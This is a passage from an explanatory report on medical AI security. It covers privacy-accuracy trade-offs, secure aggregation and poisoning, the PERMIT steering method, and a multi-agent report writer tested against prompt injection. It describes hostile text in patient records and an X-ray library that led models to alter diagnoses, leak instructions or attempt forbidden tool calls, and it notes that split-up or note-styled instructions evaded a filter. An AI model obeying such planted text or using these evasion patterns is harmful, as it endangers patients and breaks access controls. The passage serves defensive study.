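Clipping gradients and adding noise both reduce accuracy, probably most for small groups of patients. If the noise is typically twice the clipping length, 100 patients whose gradients point the same way produce a combined signal 50 times as large as the noise, while three patients with a rare disease produce one only 1.5 times as large. Hayes cites earlier research in which differential privacy increased error much more for poorly represented groups than on average.

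Private training lowered the performance of medical models by different amounts in two studies. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays. With an *ε* of 7.89, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Private training mostly didn't increase differences by age or sex, although there were signs that performance fell more for difficult diagnoses and some patient groups. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), Suriyakumar and colleagues found steeper losses in models that read X-rays or predicted deaths in hospital, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions.

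The chest X-ray result suggests that privacy protection reduces accuracy only slightly, but its *ε* of 7.89 is close to the 8 in the example above. The choice is hardest for developers of rare-disease models, because membership inference can harm those patients most and there is so little data to offset the noise.

### What secure aggregation hides

In federated learning, hospitals can use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

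Suppose the updates of hospitals A, B and C are 4, 7 and 1. A and B share the number 20, A and C share 5, and B and C share 11. A sends 4 + 20 + 5 = 29, B sends 7 − 20 + 11 = −2, and C sends 1 − 5 − 11 = −15. The server adds these to get 12, the correct total, but the individual updates stay hidden from it.

This prevents the server from rebuilding a scan from one hospital's update. But the total of the updates remains visible, so if only two hospitals take part, either can subtract its own update to find the other's. The finished model is also just as vulnerable to membership inference as before. Hospitals can limit that leak by adding differential privacy, which usually makes the model less accurate.

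Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to stop. The checks in the first section test each participant's update or compare it with the others, and a server that sees only the total can't do either. A consortium that trusts its server but not all of its members might be safer without secure aggregation, unless it uses a more elaborate version that can check updates without revealing them.

### Asking a model to refuse or denying it access

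A developer can tell a hospital's chatbot not to reveal certain records, or build the software so that the chatbot never receives them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, tested how well the first approach works and proposed an improvement. Their dataset had about 16,000 health-care documents and four kinds of user, including medical staff and accountants, each with four permission levels.

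Their method, PERMIT, acts on the numbers inside the language model while it writes. The researchers compared these numbers with and without a stated permission level and found that most of the difference lay in a few directions. Write *h* for the list of numbers at one layer and *R* for a matrix that picks out those directions, so that *z* = *Rh*. PERMIT learns a corrected version, *z*′, for each permission level and applies:

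new *h* = *h* + *α* *R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*)

The constant *α* sets how strong the correction is. A value of about 0.5 worked best, because a weaker correction let restricted details through and a stronger one also suppressed permitted information.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Leakage is the percentage of answers that disclosed something the user was not allowed to see. Answer quality combines how much of the permitted information the model gave with how much of its answer was correct.

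| Method | Leakage, no attack | Leakage, hostile text | Answer quality, hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions stated in the prompt | 9.0 | 14.0 | 82.3 |
| ControlNet, an earlier method | 1.0 | 7.8 | 71.8 |
| PERMIT, first version | 0.0 | 1.0 | 83.5 |
| PERMIT, second version | 0.1 | 2.2 | 81.9 |

Without any permission rules, the model leaked restricted information in 96.8% of answers. Stating the rules in the prompt helped a lot, but the benefit depended on the model. With prompt rules alone, 42.2% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers still leaked restricted information even without an attack, compared with 2.5% and 11.0% with the two versions of PERMIT. The first version took 0.01 to 0.14 seconds longer per answer than prompt rules alone.

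PERMIT therefore has little downside, but at a 1.0% leak rate, someone who sent 1,000 hostile questions of this kind could still expect about ten disclosures. The restricted text also remains in the model's input, and the hostile prompts were fairly simple, such as a user claiming to be an administrator. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, accept that a stronger attacker might succeed, and recommend using PERMIT in addition to ordinary access control.

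### An assistant with fewer permissions

The redesigned medical report writer that Kearns tested relies on restricting access. It divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task, data and tools. For example, the agent that compares X-rays can't see the patient's personal details. The hospital's server assembles the instructions, so users can no longer edit them in a browser. Each report starts a new conversation, and the software blocks agents from using any tool that isn't on their approved list.

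The table shows how many attacks worked through patients' records and the X-ray library, by what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose patient records, instructions or other hidden data | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Make the assistant misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Change the diagnosis, through the X-ray library | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
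| Change the diagnosis, through the patient's record | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The three remaining disclosures revealed the system's own instructions or technical details. In six of the seven attacks on tools, the hostile text led the model to try the forbidden call, but the software blocked it because the model lacked permission.

A filter that searched for known kinds of hostile text helped less. Of 20 attacks written into patients' records, it rejected two, both of which used crude commands. It missed instructions with the words split up and those written like a doctor's notes. Of the 43 attempts that worked on the original design but failed on the new one, the filter could have stopped at most six.

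The reports' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. The main drawback was delay, with the median report taking 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. The price per report rose by no more than 20% for four of the five models, and by 51% for the smallest model on Covid-19 reports.

These results favour the redesign as a whole, but Kearns didn't test its parts separately, and the original was unusually insecure. A single assistant with tight permissions might have done as well.

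Restricting the assistant's permissions can't stop a false diagnosis, because the assistant needs permission to write diagnoses. Kearns suggests that the software should copy the X-ray classifier's result straight into the report, so that hostile text can't change it, and then flag any sentence in which the language model contradicts that result. This untested proposal would help with the Covid-19 probability, but not with a conclusion that only a doctor's note supports.

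CaMeL, another system that Kearns describes, applies a similar principle to actions. It plans its steps using only the user's request, so text in a retrieved document can't add a step, and it tracks where each piece of data may go. In a general test of AI agents, it solved most tasks with provable security but was somewhat less useful than an unprotected agent. CaMeL wouldn't stop a false statement in a letter from appearing in the summary.

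### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Neither PERMIT nor the redesigned report writer was tested against an attacker who adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

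Fixed tests are misleading because a developer can train or adjust a filter until it stops a known list of attacks, but a real attacker will try something else. Similarly, some defences against the reconstruction attacks on faces worked only until Smith and colleagues changed how the attack searched. A low attack success rate on a fixed list is therefore best read as a lower limit on the risk.

Restricting what a medical AI can access depends less on predicting the attacker's wording, so an adaptive test should look for mistakes in the permissions, such as a tool that returns more of a patient's record than its designer intended.

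### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. If a device can connect to the internet, federal law requires its maker to submit a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA also asks for a threat model and security testing.

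In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance specifically on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft covers data poisoning, evasion, data leakage, and attacks that copy a model or extract information from it. In it, the FDA asks makers to explain how they control these risks and to report how well the device works for different groups of patients. Those reports could reveal whether differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Like Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the draft doesn't set a minimum level of resistance to attacks, and even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation.

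Many hospital assistants fall outside these rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA revised its guidance on this second exclusion in January 2026. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, but a general-purpose chatbot may still not count as a device if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

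An AI assistant that summarises referral letters for a doctor could therefore fall outside FDA review, even though a letter could be written to manipulate it. Privacy law still applies to the records it reads, but the hospital may have to arrange the security testing itself.
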